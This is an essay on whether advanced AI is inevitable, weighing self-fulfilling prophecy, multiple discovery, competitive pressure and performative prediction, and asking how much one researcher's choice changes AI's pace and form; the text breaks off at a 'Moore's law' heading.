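# Is AI inevitable? Self-fulfilling forecasts and the influence of individual researchers on AI development

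## What it means to say that AI is coming anyway

The inevitability claim about artificial intelligence (AI) is that somebody will build highly capable AI systems regardless of what any one person or group chooses now. Many people who build such systems believe this, as do many who wish that nobody would build them. Tacheva, Appedu and Wright (2024) noted in *AI as “Unstoppable” and Other Inevitability Narratives in Tech* that supporters and critics alike describe the advance of AI as unstoppable.

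People who say that AI is coming anyway usually also advise others how to respond. In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, the philosopher Nir Eisikovits (2024) traced the claim through several fields. Advocates tell companies that they will fall behind without AI, and tell teachers that students who never learn to use it will struggle to find work. In national security, they warn that China and Russia are already investing in AI weapons. They reach much the same conclusion in each field, that the time for doubt has passed and people can only adapt.

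For most people, the claim that AI is coming anyway is advice about a technology that others make, but for researchers at a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind), it is a forecast about the result of their own work. If enough researchers act on the forecast, they may help to make it true. How much they contribute, and how much any one of them could change by acting differently, depends on exactly what is being forecast.

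### From a forecast to a reason

Set out in full, the reasoning runs like this:

1. AI will come whatever I do.
2. So my refusing to work on it would change nothing.
3. Refusing would cost me my job and whatever influence I have, so I keep working.
4. Others reason the same way, the work goes on, and AI comes.

A researcher deciding whether to stay needs only lines 1 to 3. Line 4 describes what an outsider would see after many people had reasoned this way, which would look like proof that line 1 was right.

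The weak joint lies between lines 1 and 2. Line 2 denies that the refusal would have any counterfactual effect, meaning a difference between what happened because of a choice and what would have happened without it. Take an invented case. With a certain engineer on the staff, a lab finishes a new model in March 2030. Without her it finishes in June, and it skips a safety test on which she would have insisted. The model comes either way, so line 1 is true. Line 2 is still false, because her absence costs the lab three months and costs the public a test. (Whether she does more good by staying or by leaving is a separate matter, and in this case the two effects may well pull in opposite directions.)

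Saying that AI is coming anyway can also confuse one person's influence with that of many. Each of a lab's thousand engineers may be right that it would manage without her, but it doesn't follow that the lab would manage without all of them.

### Whether, when and in what form

"AI is coming anyway" runs together at least three claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What has to be true | What a refusal might still change |
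|---|---|---|
| Someone will build AI at all | At least one capable group keeps trying until it succeeds | The date, the builders and the design |
| Someone will build it by about a given date | Enough money, computing power and skilled people go into the work in time | The builders and the design |
| Given people will build it in a given form | Those people will go ahead, and will make the same choices whoever leaves or objects | Nothing of importance |

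The claim that someone will build AI at all is the easiest to defend, partly because it is hard to refute. It has no deadline, so a defender can always answer "not yet". It is also vague, because some AI already exists and the dispute is about more capable systems, often without saying how capable. A claim about pace, or how soon AI systems will reach a given level of ability, is easier to refute because it has a date attached. The claim about form concerns the direction of development: which kinds of AI people build, who builds them, for what use and with what safeguards.

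Refusing to work on AI can change the pace or direction of its development even if someone will build it regardless. People who argue that AI is inevitable tend to overlook this. They give reasons to think that someone will eventually succeed, and then conclude that nobody's choices matter.

*Prophets of Inevitability*, a 1998 column in MIT Technology Review by the political theorist Langdon Winner, pointed out that household refrigerators could have burned natural gas. They run on electric motors because the electric power industry swayed consumers' choices decades ago. The example shows that the refrigerator's design was not inevitable, though mechanical cooling may still have been bound to reach the kitchen.

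People can still change how a technology is used after it has arrived. *Taking apart the roads ahead*, an academic study of failed predictions about information technology, argues that many users have the power to resist the futures that others prescribe for them, and that this resistance helps to explain why so many of those futures never fully arrived. Eisikovits gives the example of smartphones, which seemed a fact of life for about fifteen years. When data on harm to teenagers' mental health began to appear, school districts across the United States started to ban them in classrooms. Smartphones are still with us, so the bans are evidence that people can change a technology's direction, but they are little evidence about whether anyone could have stopped it.

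Many claims of inevitability rest on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* defines the naive version as the idea that technology develops solely from an internal dynamic. Chandler (1995) called determinism the most popular and influential theory of how technology and society relate, but noted that scholars were increasingly questioning it and cautioned that rigorous proof in this area is difficult if not impossible. The startup Mechanize defended a view of this kind about AI in a 2025 essay.

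However, a person can believe that AI is inevitable without being a determinist. They may expect it because companies fear their rivals and investors expect a return. This is a prediction about people, and it depends on their reasons for building and funding AI, which may include the belief that AI is inevitable.

### A sound bank and a false rumour

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) gave a name to beliefs that make themselves true. His main example is an invented bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is flourishing, and it can readily turn a large part of its resources into cash. One Wednesday, a rumour spreads that it is insolvent, and depositors queue to rescue their savings. No ordinary bank can repay everyone at once, so even a depositor who doubts the rumour has reason to join the queue before the money runs out. The queues grow through Thursday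 and the bank fails, which makes the initially false rumour true.

Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that leads people to behave in a new way, which then makes the belief come true. If the belief did not have to be false at first, the term would cover any correct forecast that people happened to act on. Merton contrasts such prophecies with astronomers' predictions about Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit. In one of his shorter examples, two nations believe that war between them is inevitable. Each responds to the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation helps cause the war.

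Some claims about AI may be like the comet forecast, which belief can't affect, and others like the bank forecast, which belief can make true. Someone might eventually build highly capable AI whatever people believed, even if the date and the builders depended heavily on what investors and engineers expected. In that case, the belief that AI was coming would be correct without being self-fulfilling, although beliefs about its pace and direction would help make themselves true.

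The run made the rumour of the bank's insolvency true, but no run could have made it true that the bank was bound to fail whatever its depositors did. Similarly, if people build AI because they all expect it, the forecast "AI will come" turns out right, but the claim that AI was inevitable is still wrong, because other choices would have led to a different outcome.

After the event, a forecast that helped cause its own outcome is hard to distinguish from one that would have come true anyway. Merton wrote of a "reign of error", in which the prophet points to what happened as proof of having been right from the beginning. To tell the two apart, he looked for cases where the belief, or the conduct it produced, had changed. White trade unionists in the United States had kept Black workers out of their unions, saying they were strikebreakers. Shut out of unions and many jobs, thousands of Black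 workers took the work that employers offered during strikes. In industries where the unions later admitted them, Black strikebreakers all but disappeared, which indicates that the exclusion had produced the behaviour that supposedly justified it. Nobody can make that comparison for AI as a whole, so evidence has to come from narrower cases, where some researchers or countries acted on a different expectation.

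Merton did not think that telling people the truth would usually be enough to break such a loop, and he put more faith in changing institutions. In the 1920s an average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations, and in the years around the crash of 1929 the average rose to 2,276. In the twelve years after the government began to insure deposits and passed other banking laws, it fell to 28. These figures probably overstate the reform's effect, because many of the weakest banks had already failed. But it is clear enough how insurance helped, since a depositor with insured savings has little to gain from joining a run, whatever the rumours.

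Merton also mentioned the opposite case in a footnote. A "suicidal" prophecy, now more often called self-defeating, changes people's behaviour so that what it predicts does not happen. A warning about AI could work this way. Hearing that AI is coming might lead one person to join a frontier lab and another to push for legislation.

*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in an Oxford handbook, recounts how his term soon passed from sociology into everyday English. Brandmayr (2022), in *The Political Flexibility of the Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, describes the theory as flexible and counts it among the most successful in the discipline. It should therefore be used with some care, because a popular forecast is easily called self-fulfilling without evidence that it was false at the outset. Such evidence has to address what would have happened without the forecast.

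### Weizenbaum's objection

The best-known early critic of the inevitability claim in computing was Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements back into questions, and was disturbed by how seriously people took it. He had doubts about his profession even before the public reacted to ELIZA, and at a 1965 symposium he urged computer professionals to learn to say "I will not do this".

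His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience". The charge is that someone who truly believes a development will happen regardless has no need to feel responsible for it and can keep working with an easy mind.

In the book, Weizenbaum also suggests why technologies look inevitable in hindsight. In a passage reproduced on the website Edge, he grants that once people have built the computer deeply enough into a structure, they can no longer remove it without wrecking the whole. But he denies that post-war society needed the computer to survive, and argues that it became indispensable because government and business embraced it uncritically. One example comes from his own career, when he helped design an early computer banking system for the Bank of America at a time when the number of cheques was growing fast. In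 *Weizenbaum examines computers and society*, an interview for an MIT newspaper, he told ben-Aaron (1985) that without computers the banks might have had to decentralise or reorganise by region. He was guessing, as his "might" suggests he knew, but he did name an alternative, which people who speak of inevitability seldom try to do.

The interview also has his plainest statement against the argument from inevitability. Weizenbaum said scientists tell themselves that science and technology are autonomous and follow their own logic. He called this "profoundly false" but comfortable, because it leads to the thought that if I don't do it, someone else will. He still thought some developments were predictable, and said it was obvious, given the society he lived in, that the military would take up an invention like the computer. But he attributed this to "concrete realities" rather than pure logic,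 and people can change their social arrangements but not logic.

Weizenbaum's essay "Not Without Us" appeared in 1986 in *Computers and Society*, the newsletter of the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group SIGCAS. In it, he argued to computer professionals that the development of new weapons could not go on without them. He meant that computer scientists were indispensable as a group, even if each of them was easy to replace. His argument therefore does not refute an engineer who says that her own resignation would change nothing, but it implies that she has overlooked what she could do together with others.

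When asked about the younger computer scientists at MIT, Weizenbaum said only that progress "might be somewhat slower" if concern like his were widespread and deep-rooted, and that he had little means of measuring it. He had some reason to think that the concern was more common than it looked. In a letter of March 1976 to the social critic Lewis Mumford, he reported that colleagues had thanked him for his book and told him that they shared many of his worries, but had never voiced them in public. The historian Zachary Loeb, who studied these letters, argues that Weizenbaum belonged to a community of critics, though he often felt alone.

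### Sincere, convenient or both

In his column of March 1998, Winner extended the objection from engineers to the public at large. He criticized forecasters of the early internet years, including the economist Lester Thurow, who described technological change as a "tectonic force", and Kevin Kelly of *Wired*, who had drawn up twelve "laws" of the digital era. Winner answered that historians and sociologists who study how technologies develop find choices and conflicts rather than such forces. He then proposed his own "law of self-fulfilling prophecy", which holds that if everyone thinks technological trends are inescapable, they probably will become so.

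The citizens in Winner's column bring the forecast about by doing nothing, whereas the depositors in Merton's example ruin their bank by acting. The citizens ought to have a say in how schools, clinics and workplaces use technology, but they stay out of it because they see no point in fighting the inevitable. Weizenbaum's engineers differ from both groups because they simply carry on with their jobs. The column asserts its law without testing it, and the law depends heavily on the qualifier "probably". Public passivity can only decide matters in which the public would otherwise have had some influence.

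In more recent academic work, Tacheva and colleagues examined the rhetoric itself in more than 1,200 items, including company statements, policy briefs, scholarly papers and media stories. They found the idea that technology follows a single path combined with the idea of a race, in which the "someone else" who will build AI if "we" do not is an enemy nation. They conclude that such talk shapes which AI systems people make and narrows what they can imagine making. They are declared opponents of the AI industry, which does not necessarily undermine their reading of the texts. The more serious problem is that a collection of texts cannot establish what the labs would have built if people had written something else.

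Several of these critics point to the motives for believing that a technology is inevitable. Winner observed that the prophets of his day earned lecture fees and book contracts, while their audiences took comfort in the idea that somebody had already scripted the future. Eisikovits similarly notes that AI companies make their money from the adoption of AI, so they have an obvious interest in its seeming inevitable. The belief also allows an employee of such a company to keep a well-paid and absorbing job without having to defend it.

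None of this shows that people who make the claim are insincere or wrong. An executive may use it to raise money and still believe it, and someone who dreads AI and has nothing to sell may believe it just as firmly. Eisikovits grants that the argument has real force in national security, where a country that holds back may put itself at risk, but he adds that accepting it entirely means overlooking the chance to agree on limits with adversaries. A convenient belief still deserves closer scrutiny, because its holders have less reason to question it.

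## Whether technologies arrive in a fixed order

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) give the fullest recent defence of the inevitability claim in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses now. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can slow the water but cannot keep it from the valley floor. The three have a business interest in the claim because they founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate the whole economy, and they close by inviting software engineers to join them.

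Their argument rests on four premises:

1. **Inventions depend on earlier ones.** Nobody could make a telescope before people knew how to grind lenses. Barnett and colleagues call the resulting chart of dependencies the "tech tree", and they hold that people discover it rather than design it.
2. **Simultaneous discovery is common.** Two or more people often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, which sociologists call a multiple. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France, each unaware of the other, found the process that smelters still use to make aluminium.
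3. **Isolated societies converge.** When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, currency, a concept of zero and a tax bureaucracy, as the Spanish did, after more than 10,000 years of separate development.
4. **Invention follows soon after it becomes possible.** The founders estimate from the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia that enough compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models) to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

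They extend the argument from invention in general to AI by adding that people cannot hold back a technology that offers a quick, overwhelming advantage and has no good substitute. They exclude human cloning, because its benefits would take decades to arrive, and nuclear power, because it has substitutes. They expect AI to bring such an advantage, and systems that replace workers to outcompete tools that help them. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, but a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms.

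So they claim both that someone will build highly capable AI and that it will take a particular form. But they must think its arrival date can change, since they accept that bans can cause delay and want people to speed up automation, partly because it could bring medical cures to billions of people alive today.

### What the tech tree leaves open

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, but it implies a fixed order for two inventions only when one of them needs the other. Ten inventions that do not depend on one another could arrive in more than 3.6 million orders.

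Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, said in a February 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that people could in principle have invented seat belts before cars and had them ready when cars became common. Much AI safety work relies on the same hope that a little extra effort can make a protective technology arrive earlier. Dafoe thinks the idea is very important but hard to carry out, because someone has to identify two paths that would both work, which any business would love to know, and then foresee where each one leads.

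The history of the wheel in Mesoamerica is evidence against the third premise. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize founders, points out that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but never on carts, although the Maya built paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals, but Drago answers that people can push wheelbarrows. Whoever is right, these societies had the idea of the wheel and did not use it for transport, so two societies can arrive at the same idea and use it differently.

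The dates are a bigger problem, because people in Mesopotamia were writing before 3000 BCE and Mesoamericans began only in the first millennium BCE. If both were following the same sequence of technologies, one was about two thousand years behind the other. The Americas are also the best test available, because the early societies of Europe, Asia and North Africa could copy from their neighbours. Societies can also lose abilities they once had. Drago notes that after Greek craftsmen built a geared device for tracking the heavens in the second century BCE, nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century.

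Isolated societies are therefore decent evidence that large farming states will eventually develop writing and bureaucracy, though they are poor evidence about when. A two-thousand-year lag is small compared with ten thousand years of separation, but in AI even a twenty-year lag could change who builds the technology and what they know about making it safe.

### Counting simultaneous discoveries

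The second premise has the most data behind it. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that inventions become inevitable once the preconditions are in place, and that none depends on a single inventor. Robert Merton, who also named the self-fulfilling prophecy, added evidence from about 260 cases in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961). He argued that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining.

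Barnett and colleagues quote Merton in support but pass over a condition he attached. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and a good number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Knowledge and tools may accumulate without anyone planning it, but attention depends on what people think is worth pursuing and what others will pay for.

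A list of discoveries that several people made independently doesn't show how common such discoveries are, because it leaves out those that only one person made. The writer Brian Potter tried to fix this in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) by starting from a list of about 190 important inventions made between 1800 and 1970 and looking for rivals to each inventor. In 105 cases he found at least a second serious attempt or a second description of a workable mechanism. In 72 he found a second success or near-success. In the other 118, or 62% of the list, at most one person or team succeeded or came close.

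Rates for ordinary research are far lower. The economist Matt Clancy reviewed several attempts to measure them in *How common is independent discovery?* Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, deposit their models in a shared data bank before publication. Researchers used these records to find that, for 2.9% of proteins, a separate team had worked on a closely related one. A 1966 survey of scientists suggests a similar rate of about 2.5% per project. Among American patents, disputes over who invented first suggest a rate of only 0.02%.

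Clancy uses the figures for papers to estimate roughly how long an abandoned idea would stay unpublished. If the chance that someone else publishes it is 2% a year, the chance that it is still unpublished after twenty years is 67%. At 3% a year, it is 54%. But more people work on problems that look important. In structural biology, the most popular group of proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. If an important idea has a 10% chance of being published each year, the chance that it is still unpublished after twenty years drops to 12%. Clancy concludes that the main trunk of knowledge is fairly robust, but the positions of its branches and twigs are not.

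He worries most about discoveries whose importance nobody sees in advance, since few people will be looking for them. Potter's list includes some inventions of that kind, and its overall rate of multiples is still high. Potter treats this as weak evidence because he did not count those inventions separately.

Wars have provided something closer to an experiment. The First World War split scientists into two camps that could barely read each other's journals, and the share of their citations that went to papers from the other side fell by 85%. Clancy recounts that the titles of the two camps' papers also grew less alike with each year of the war. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians made discoveries in different orders, and the Soviets built up whole fields that Americans had hardly touched. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on one problem for twenty years and had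 asked everyone in America who might help before he turned to a Soviet colleague, whose compatriots had done a lot of work on such problems.

### What chance alone would produce

The two findings, that important inventions are often multiples and that many discoveries have only one finder, fit together better than they might seem to. Suppose that many people are searching independently, and that a given discovery has on average *m* finders in some period. The chance that exactly *k* people find it then follows the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counting independent events:

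P(*k*) = *m*<sup>*k*</sup> e<sup>−*m*</sup> / *k*!

If discoveries have an average of one finder each, the chance that nobody makes a given discovery is e<sup>−1</sup>, or 37%. The chance of exactly one finder is also 37%, and the chance of two or more is 26%.

| Average number of finders in the period | Nobody finds it | One person finds it | Two or more find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% |
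| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% |

The psychologist Dean Simonton tested chance models of this sort on Ogburn and Thomas's catalogue. The technology writer Kelly (2010) took Simonton's results to mean that inventors are more or less interchangeable. But a chance model also implies that many possible discoveries go unmade by chance. A historian looking back on the middle row would see only the 63% of discoveries that somebody had made. About 42% of those would be multiples, enough to fill a long list, and the other 58% would each have been made by only one person.

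The formula gives Potter's 38% share of multiple successes when the average number of finders is about 0.9. The comparison is loose, because Potter counted near-successes and the formula treats every discovery as equally easy. Still, it suggests that even among famous inventions, a typical inventor had roughly one serious rival, and sometimes none.

If the only finder had not been searching, the discovery would have been delayed by an average of one period if others kept searching at the same rate. The model does not specify the length of a period, so the delay could be two years or twenty. It also assumes a constant number of searchers, so the delay would be shorter in a field that attracts more people and money every year. In a crowded field, where a discovery has on average three other finders in the period, the chance that at least one other person makes it is 95%.

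### Rediscovery and copying in AI

The best-known multiple discovery in AI is backpropagation, a method for working out how much each connection in a neural network contributed to an error, so that training can correct it. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying method for computing derivatives in 1970, and Paul Werbos developed backpropagation in a 1974 thesis. David Parker and Yann LeCun each arrived at it around 1985, and a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous. Backpropagation would clearly have been discovered without any one of them, but neural networks that used it did not dominate the field until the 2010s, about 25 years after the 1986 paper.

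Dafoe's explanation for the delay is also a good argument that breakthroughs follow a rough timetable. The idea had little effect until compute became cheap enough to use it on a large scale. If nobody had thought of it by then, someone probably would have soon after, because any PhD student could have afforded the experiments. On this view, a breakthrough cannot matter much until the compute it needs is cheap enough, and it is unlikely to come long after that.

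GPT-4's two-year lag fits this picture, but it is a single case, which the Mechanize founders picked after the event. By 2020 OpenAI also had backers and the transformer, the network design that Google researchers had published in 2017, as well as chips. Drago argues that publishing the transformer was not in Google's commercial interest, that OpenAI began as a nonprofit with donors who expected no return, and that most people at OpenAI did not believe ChatGPT would succeed when the company released it. He thinks choices like these brought general AI decades closer, and cites as evidence that experts' forecasts of the time until it arrives have shortened tenfold since 2020. That shows how much the experts were surprised, but not how long others would have taken to make similar choices. It seems easier to defend the claim that general AI would have been delayed by several years without these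 choices than the claim that it would have been delayed by decades.

Rivals may quickly catch up on an advance they would not have made on their own. Thomas Hancock developed a process for vulcanising rubber, as Charles Goodyear had, but Potter notes that he apparently started only after studying a sample of Goodyear's rubber. Several of the historical cases in the Mechanize essay also involve the spread of an existing invention. When Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, smugglers took the designs abroad. When the United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, the software spread over the internet and the controls collapsed within five years. Such cases suggest that governments struggle to contain an invention that already exists, though China kept silk-making from spreading westwards for centuries.

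AI companies can copy each other's advances very quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to reason at length before answering. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning and kept the details of its training secret. A little over four months later, on 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek published both the model and an account of its training. Rivals had needed about a year to match GPT-4, which came out in March 2023.

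DeepSeek developed R1 partly through independent discovery and partly by following OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek's researchers had described R1's learning algorithm in February 2024, seven months before anyone outside OpenAI could try o1. However, o1's success showed every other lab that the approach was worth a large investment. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later maintained that R1 had not learned from copied examples of those models' reasoning.

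The four months therefore measure how long OpenAI kept its lead, not how much later such models would have arrived if OpenAI had never built o1. That delay could be anything from zero to a few years. The distinction matters to researchers who doubt that their own work makes a difference. A researcher at a lab that is catching up is reproducing what already exists, so their absence is unlikely to change much for the field, whereas a researcher at the leading lab may be helping to show everyone else what is possible.

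### When competition takes away the choice

Even if somebody is bound to invent a technology, it will not necessarily spread, because people who dislike it could choose not to use it. Dafoe argued, first in his doctoral research and then in a 2015 article, that military and economic competition often removes that choice. If one group adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger, its neighbours have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group, and the outcome can be one that none of them wanted. Historians who opposed determinism used to say that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe replied that competition "forces us through".

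Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years. They gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. Dafoe goes too far in saying that Japan lost the technology altogether, since villagers kept firearms for hunting. The policy lasted until a stronger power took an interest in Japan. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannon, and said he would return with more ships. After about fifteen years of upheaval, a new government took power, determined to learn everything it could from Western industry.

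The story supports both sides, because competition did decide the outcome, but only after about two hundred years. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, suggested that Japan had this freedom only because it was an island, and that a country on the Asian steppe would have faced the threat of invasion far sooner. Determinism is therefore nearly right when a technology gives its users a large advantage, when rivals can reach those who go without it, and when enough time passes for competition to have an effect.

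AI may well meet these conditions, especially between great powers. But Dafoe's mechanism explains adoption better than invention. Perry could pressure Japan because people elsewhere had already built steamships. Until someone builds a highly capable AI system, nobody can face pressure from a rival that has one, although they may well act on the fear that a rival will soon build one.

The pressure also varies over time. Dafoe grants that military competition has declined a good deal in modern times and that the world now has more of a shared culture. Some critics of the Mechanize founders build on this, arguing that humanity may get better at coordinating and could then choose its path through the tech tree. The hope is reasonable, but AI companies expect to reach their goal within years or decades, and new ways of governing the world could easily take longer.

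Dafoe also noticed that scholars' conclusions depend on how closely they look. Those who study particular decisions tend to find choice and accident, while those who study centuries tend to find patterns that nobody controlled. He compares them to scientists studying water, who can explain ripples by wind and falling stones and tides by the moon without contradiction. Even a good theory of long-run patterns can't tell a researcher what would happen next year if she turned down a job. Dafoe seems to agree, since he told Wiblin that a lot depends on key individuals at pivotal moments, and gave this as a reason for going to work at DeepMind.

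### How much of the inevitability claim survives

Drago objects that the Mechanize founders can't be proved wrong, because they can always reply that a neglected technology offered no decisive advantage. This objection applies to a claim without a deadline, but it applies less well to the argument from multiples, which evidence could have contradicted. If Potter had found rivals for only five of his 190 inventors, the case for inevitability would look very weak.

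There is good evidence that someone will build an important technology if many capable groups are looking for it and can fund the search. Highly capable AI now fits that description about as well as any technology ever has. The conclusion is conditional, because Merton's second requirement, attention, could fail if investors lost interest or governments intervened.

The evidence on timing is much weaker. Dafoe's window rules out very early breakthroughs and makes very late ones unlikely, but he does not say how wide it is. The chance model implies that a whole extra period may pass before someone else makes the discovery. AI labs copy one another quickly, which suggests short waits once a method has been shown to work, but this is little help in estimating how long the first success takes.

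The claim that AI will take a particular form has the least support. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, Kelly claims only that if history ran again, the same "abstracted" inventions would appear in roughly the same order. The word "abstracted" matters because an invention looks more inevitable the more vaguely it is described. Electric light had many inventors, but according to Lemley in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Edison found a bamboo fibre that made a better filament for a bulb others had already developed. Similarly, "machines that can do most jobs" may be close to inevitable, while who controls them, which safeguards they have, and how much warning the public gets are still undecided.

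A determinist can still think that such details matter. In *Water Above the Ocean*, another reply to the Mechanize founders, Keller calls himself a technodeterminist and believes that how a society produces things largely shapes the rest of it. He compares the coming of AI to the end of British rule in America, Canada, Australia and India. Britain was too small to hold its empire forever, so all four were going to become independent. Canada and Australia did so gradually and peacefully, while independence in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Keller objects that the founders are giving society less time to prepare by speeding AI up, and that they should defend this as a choice instead of presenting themselves as helpless.

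## How a forecast can bring about what it forecasts

Forecasts partly determine whether a discovery gets the attention that Merton thought it needed. A prediction that a technology will arrive within ten years can lead investors who believe it to fund laboratories, and students to train for the jobs they expect to find there. If the technology then arrives on time, the forecast looks like a correct description of something that would have happened anyway.

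The sociologist Harro van Lente and his colleague Arie Rip saw part of this loop in membrane technology, which filters liquids and gases. At conferences, engineers wanted to know what Shell was planning and how far companies in California had progressed, and they spoke of unstoppable trains that they were afraid of missing. Each firm that joined gave the others more reason to think the field was real. One person told van Lente that membrane technology must be worth taking into account because someone from a university was now describing its history.

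Van Lente (1993) argued in *Promising technology* that people turn promises into requirements. A promise starts as a general hope about what a technology could do. Funders and users who take it seriously then ask for a specific result by a specific year. An engineer who misses that target is then behind schedule, even though the schedule began as a guess.

### A model of belief and investment

A simple model shows when this loop matters. Let *b* be people's shared estimate of the probability that a technology will arrive by a certain date. People invest according to *b*, and *p*(*b*) is the actual probability that the technology will arrive by then, given what they invest. If *p*(*b*) is higher than *b*, people gradually become more optimistic, and if it is lower, they become less so. Belief settles where *b* = *p*(*b*), because the forecast is then correct given the investment it has caused.

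Suppose that *p* = 0.9 whatever anyone believes, perhaps because one government has already paid for the whole project. A forecast of 0.9 is then accurate without being self-fulfilling. People who call AI inevitable have something like this in mind, with *p* close to 1.

Suppose that *p* = 0.1 + 0.8*b*. The technology then has a 10% chance of being developed if nobody believes it will be, and a 90% chance if everyone is certain it will be. Belief matches the actual probability only at 0.5, since 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. The feedback between belief and investment also multiplies the effect of any outside change by five. If a cheaper chip raises the 0.1 to 0.12, investors see better odds and put in more money, which improves the odds by a further 0.8 × 0.02, and so on. These increases add up to 0.02 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.10, so belief settles at 0.6.

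Publicity alone has no such lasting effect in this case. If a burst of hype raises belief from 0.5 to 0.9, the extra investment raises the real chance only to 0.82, and belief gradually falls as people notice the difference.

| Round of revision | Belief after hype lifts it to 0.9 | Belief after a cheaper chip adds 0.02 to the chance |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
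| 3 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Eventually | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The hype column is based on the assumption that the extra money produces nothing of lasting use. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre than their customers needed, and internet companies kept using it for years after the crash. Such spending can permanently raise the starting 0.1.

Finally, suppose that investors commit their money only when *b* is at least 0.6, perhaps because a half-built factory is worthless, so that *p* is 0.2 below that threshold and 0.8 at or above it. A shared belief of either 0.2 or 0.8 is then correct, because investors all hold back at 0.2 and all commit at 0.8. Someone who talks investors up from 0.2 to 0.6 has told them something false, but their money then raises the chance to 0.8. A scare that lowers belief from 0.8 to 0.55 makes investors hold back, so the chance drops to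 0.2 and belief follows.

The model suggests that the "law of self-fulfilling prophecy" in Winner's MIT Technology Review column would hold only if belief affects investment, investment affects the outcome, and the effect is strong enough to sustain the belief after the initial excitement passes.

Believing that a technology will arrive can also make it less likely to arrive. If warnings about it mobilize opponents, the chance might be *p* = 0.9 − 0.5*b*. Belief then settles at 0.6, and feedback reduces the effect of any outside change to two-thirds of its original size.

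The model's biggest simplification is assuming that everyone shares one belief. In practice, the beliefs of people who control money matter far more than the average belief, and a few rich optimists can fund a project that most experts think is hopeless. OpenAI's early donors did something close to this.

### Predictions that change their own target

Computer scientists have studied the same problem in machine learning. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default on a loan, so it charges her a high interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay.

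A bank that notices its model has become inaccurate will usually retrain it on newer data, but the bank's own interest rates have influenced those data too. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so that retraining returns the same model. A belief at which *b* = *p*(*b*) is stable in the same sense. They proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if, among other conditions, small changes to the model have only small effects on people's behaviour. The investment threshold violates that condition, because moving belief from 0.59 to 0.60 quadruples the chance of success.

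One of their examples, slightly simplified, concerns a biased coin. It lands heads 60% of the time if the forecast is 50%, and every percentage point that the forecaster adds to the forecast raises the real chance by 0.3 points. The stable forecast is 64.3%, because the coin then really does land heads 64.3% of the time. In general, if the coin's own bias is μ and the strength of the forecast's influence is ε, the stable forecast exceeds 50% by

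μ / (1 − ε)

Here that is 10 / (1 − 0.3), or 14.3 points. The investment model uses the same formula with 0.8 in place of 0.3, which gives its multiplier of five.

A forecaster can get a better score by exaggerating than by choosing the stable forecast. Perdomo and colleagues show that the forecast with the smallest average squared error exceeds 50% by μ / (1 − 2ε), which makes it 75% in this example. The coin then lands heads only 67.5% of the time, but the exaggeration has made it more predictable, so the average squared error falls from 0.230 to 0.225.

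*Performative Prediction*, a later review of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), describes two ways a forecaster can reduce errors: learning how the world works and steering the world towards the forecast. The coin forecaster does some of both, with no motive except a good score. A forecaster who also owns shares in the coin has a much stronger reason to steer.

Stability is also little reason to prefer a forecast. *Outside the Echo Chamber*, a 2021 paper on performative risk, describes a case in which retraining leads to the model with the highest expected loss. A forecast may match its outcome perfectly even when a different forecast would have turned out better for everybody, including the forecaster.

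### Moore's law

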